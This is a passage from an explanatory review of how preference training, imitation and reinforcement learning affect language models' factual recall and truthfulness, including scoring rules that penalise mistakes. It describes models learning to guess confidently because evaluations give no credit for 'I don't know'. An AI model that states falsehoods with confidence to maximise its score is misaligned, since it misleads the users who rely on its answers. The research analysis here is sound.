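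Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found the opposite in 2022, when their large RLHF models improved on TruthfulQA. Their smaller models lost ability on many tests, so size may explain part of the difference. The training recipe may explain more, because Li and colleagues found that most of the decline came from the imitation stage, which Bai and colleagues had skipped.

The preferred answer in a comparison can still be poor, because it only has to beat one other answer. In one pair that Li and colleagues flagged as likely to harm truthfulness, a user asks for the best-selling candy in the US, and neither answer names one. Preference training would teach the model that one evasion is slightly better than the other, whereas imitation would teach it to copy the preferred evasion. Despite the paper's title, its results on truthfulness are therefore mostly evidence against imitating preferred answers,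 not against RLHF in the strict sense.

TruthfulQA also differs from a trivia test, because a model can score better by becoming more sceptical, without recalling more facts. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, medical fine-tuning lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 64.8 to 49.0, while its score on MMLU's non-medical subjects stayed about the same. A rise or fall in a model's TruthfulQA score is therefore weak evidence about how many facts it can recall.

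One possible fix is to keep preference training but base the preferences on accuracy, as Yang and colleagues did with DPO. In each pair, the preferred answer was correct and the rejected answer was the model's most frequent mistake in 16 tries. This raised scores on Natural Questions by only 0.3 to 1.5 points, compared with 13 to 16 points for reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does better because it keeps sampling new answers from the model as it changes, while the DPO pairs stay fixed. Better preferences may therefore not be enough if the model doesn't have to recall answers itself during training.

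### When guessing pays

Rewarding a model only for correct answers encourages it to guess, because "I don't know" earns no reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is why confident falsehoods survive post-training. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The researchers, three of whom work at OpenAI, examined ten popular tests of language models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Tuning a model to do well on such tests in effect trains it to guess.

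Kalai and colleagues trace the errors back to pretraining. A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so a model has to learn each birthday separately. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, they calculate that a base model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. This calculation assumes that the model is well calibrated, as GPT-4 was before reinforcement learning but not after it. So when an assistant gets a fact wrong, the base model may never have learned it either.

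Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state how confident a model should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50% a mistake costs 1 point, and at 90% it costs 9.

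The scoring rule can greatly affect how two models compare. In a further experiment, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to all the unknown training questions with "I don't know". This model answered only 58.7% of the test questions but got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original answers tried every question and got 43.0% right. The table lists what each model would score per 100 questions.

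| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined | One point per correct answer | Also minus one per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct fact | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 | 43.0 | −14.0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 36.3 | +13.9 |

Teaching the model to answer "I don't know" lowered its score by nearly 7 points under the usual scoring rule, which could be read as a loss of knowledge. Users do lose some correct answers, because the model now declines some questions it could have answered correctly, but it also makes fewer than half as many mistakes. The relabelling also protected the model against long training. After 50 passes through the training data, it was still 61.8% accurate on the questions it answered.

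Kalai and colleagues support their case with an argument and a survey of tests, but they didn't change the scoring and retrain a model to test it. Their case also doesn't single out human feedback, because a rater, unlike an answer key, can prefer an honest "I don't know" to a confident mistake. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version published in Nature in May 2026, lists RLHF among the effective remedies for hallucination. The all-or-nothing reward that improved recall so much in Yang and colleagues' experiments is the kind of scoring Kalai and colleagues warn about. A model trained with that reward alone would recall more facts but get no reward for admitting when it doesn't know one.
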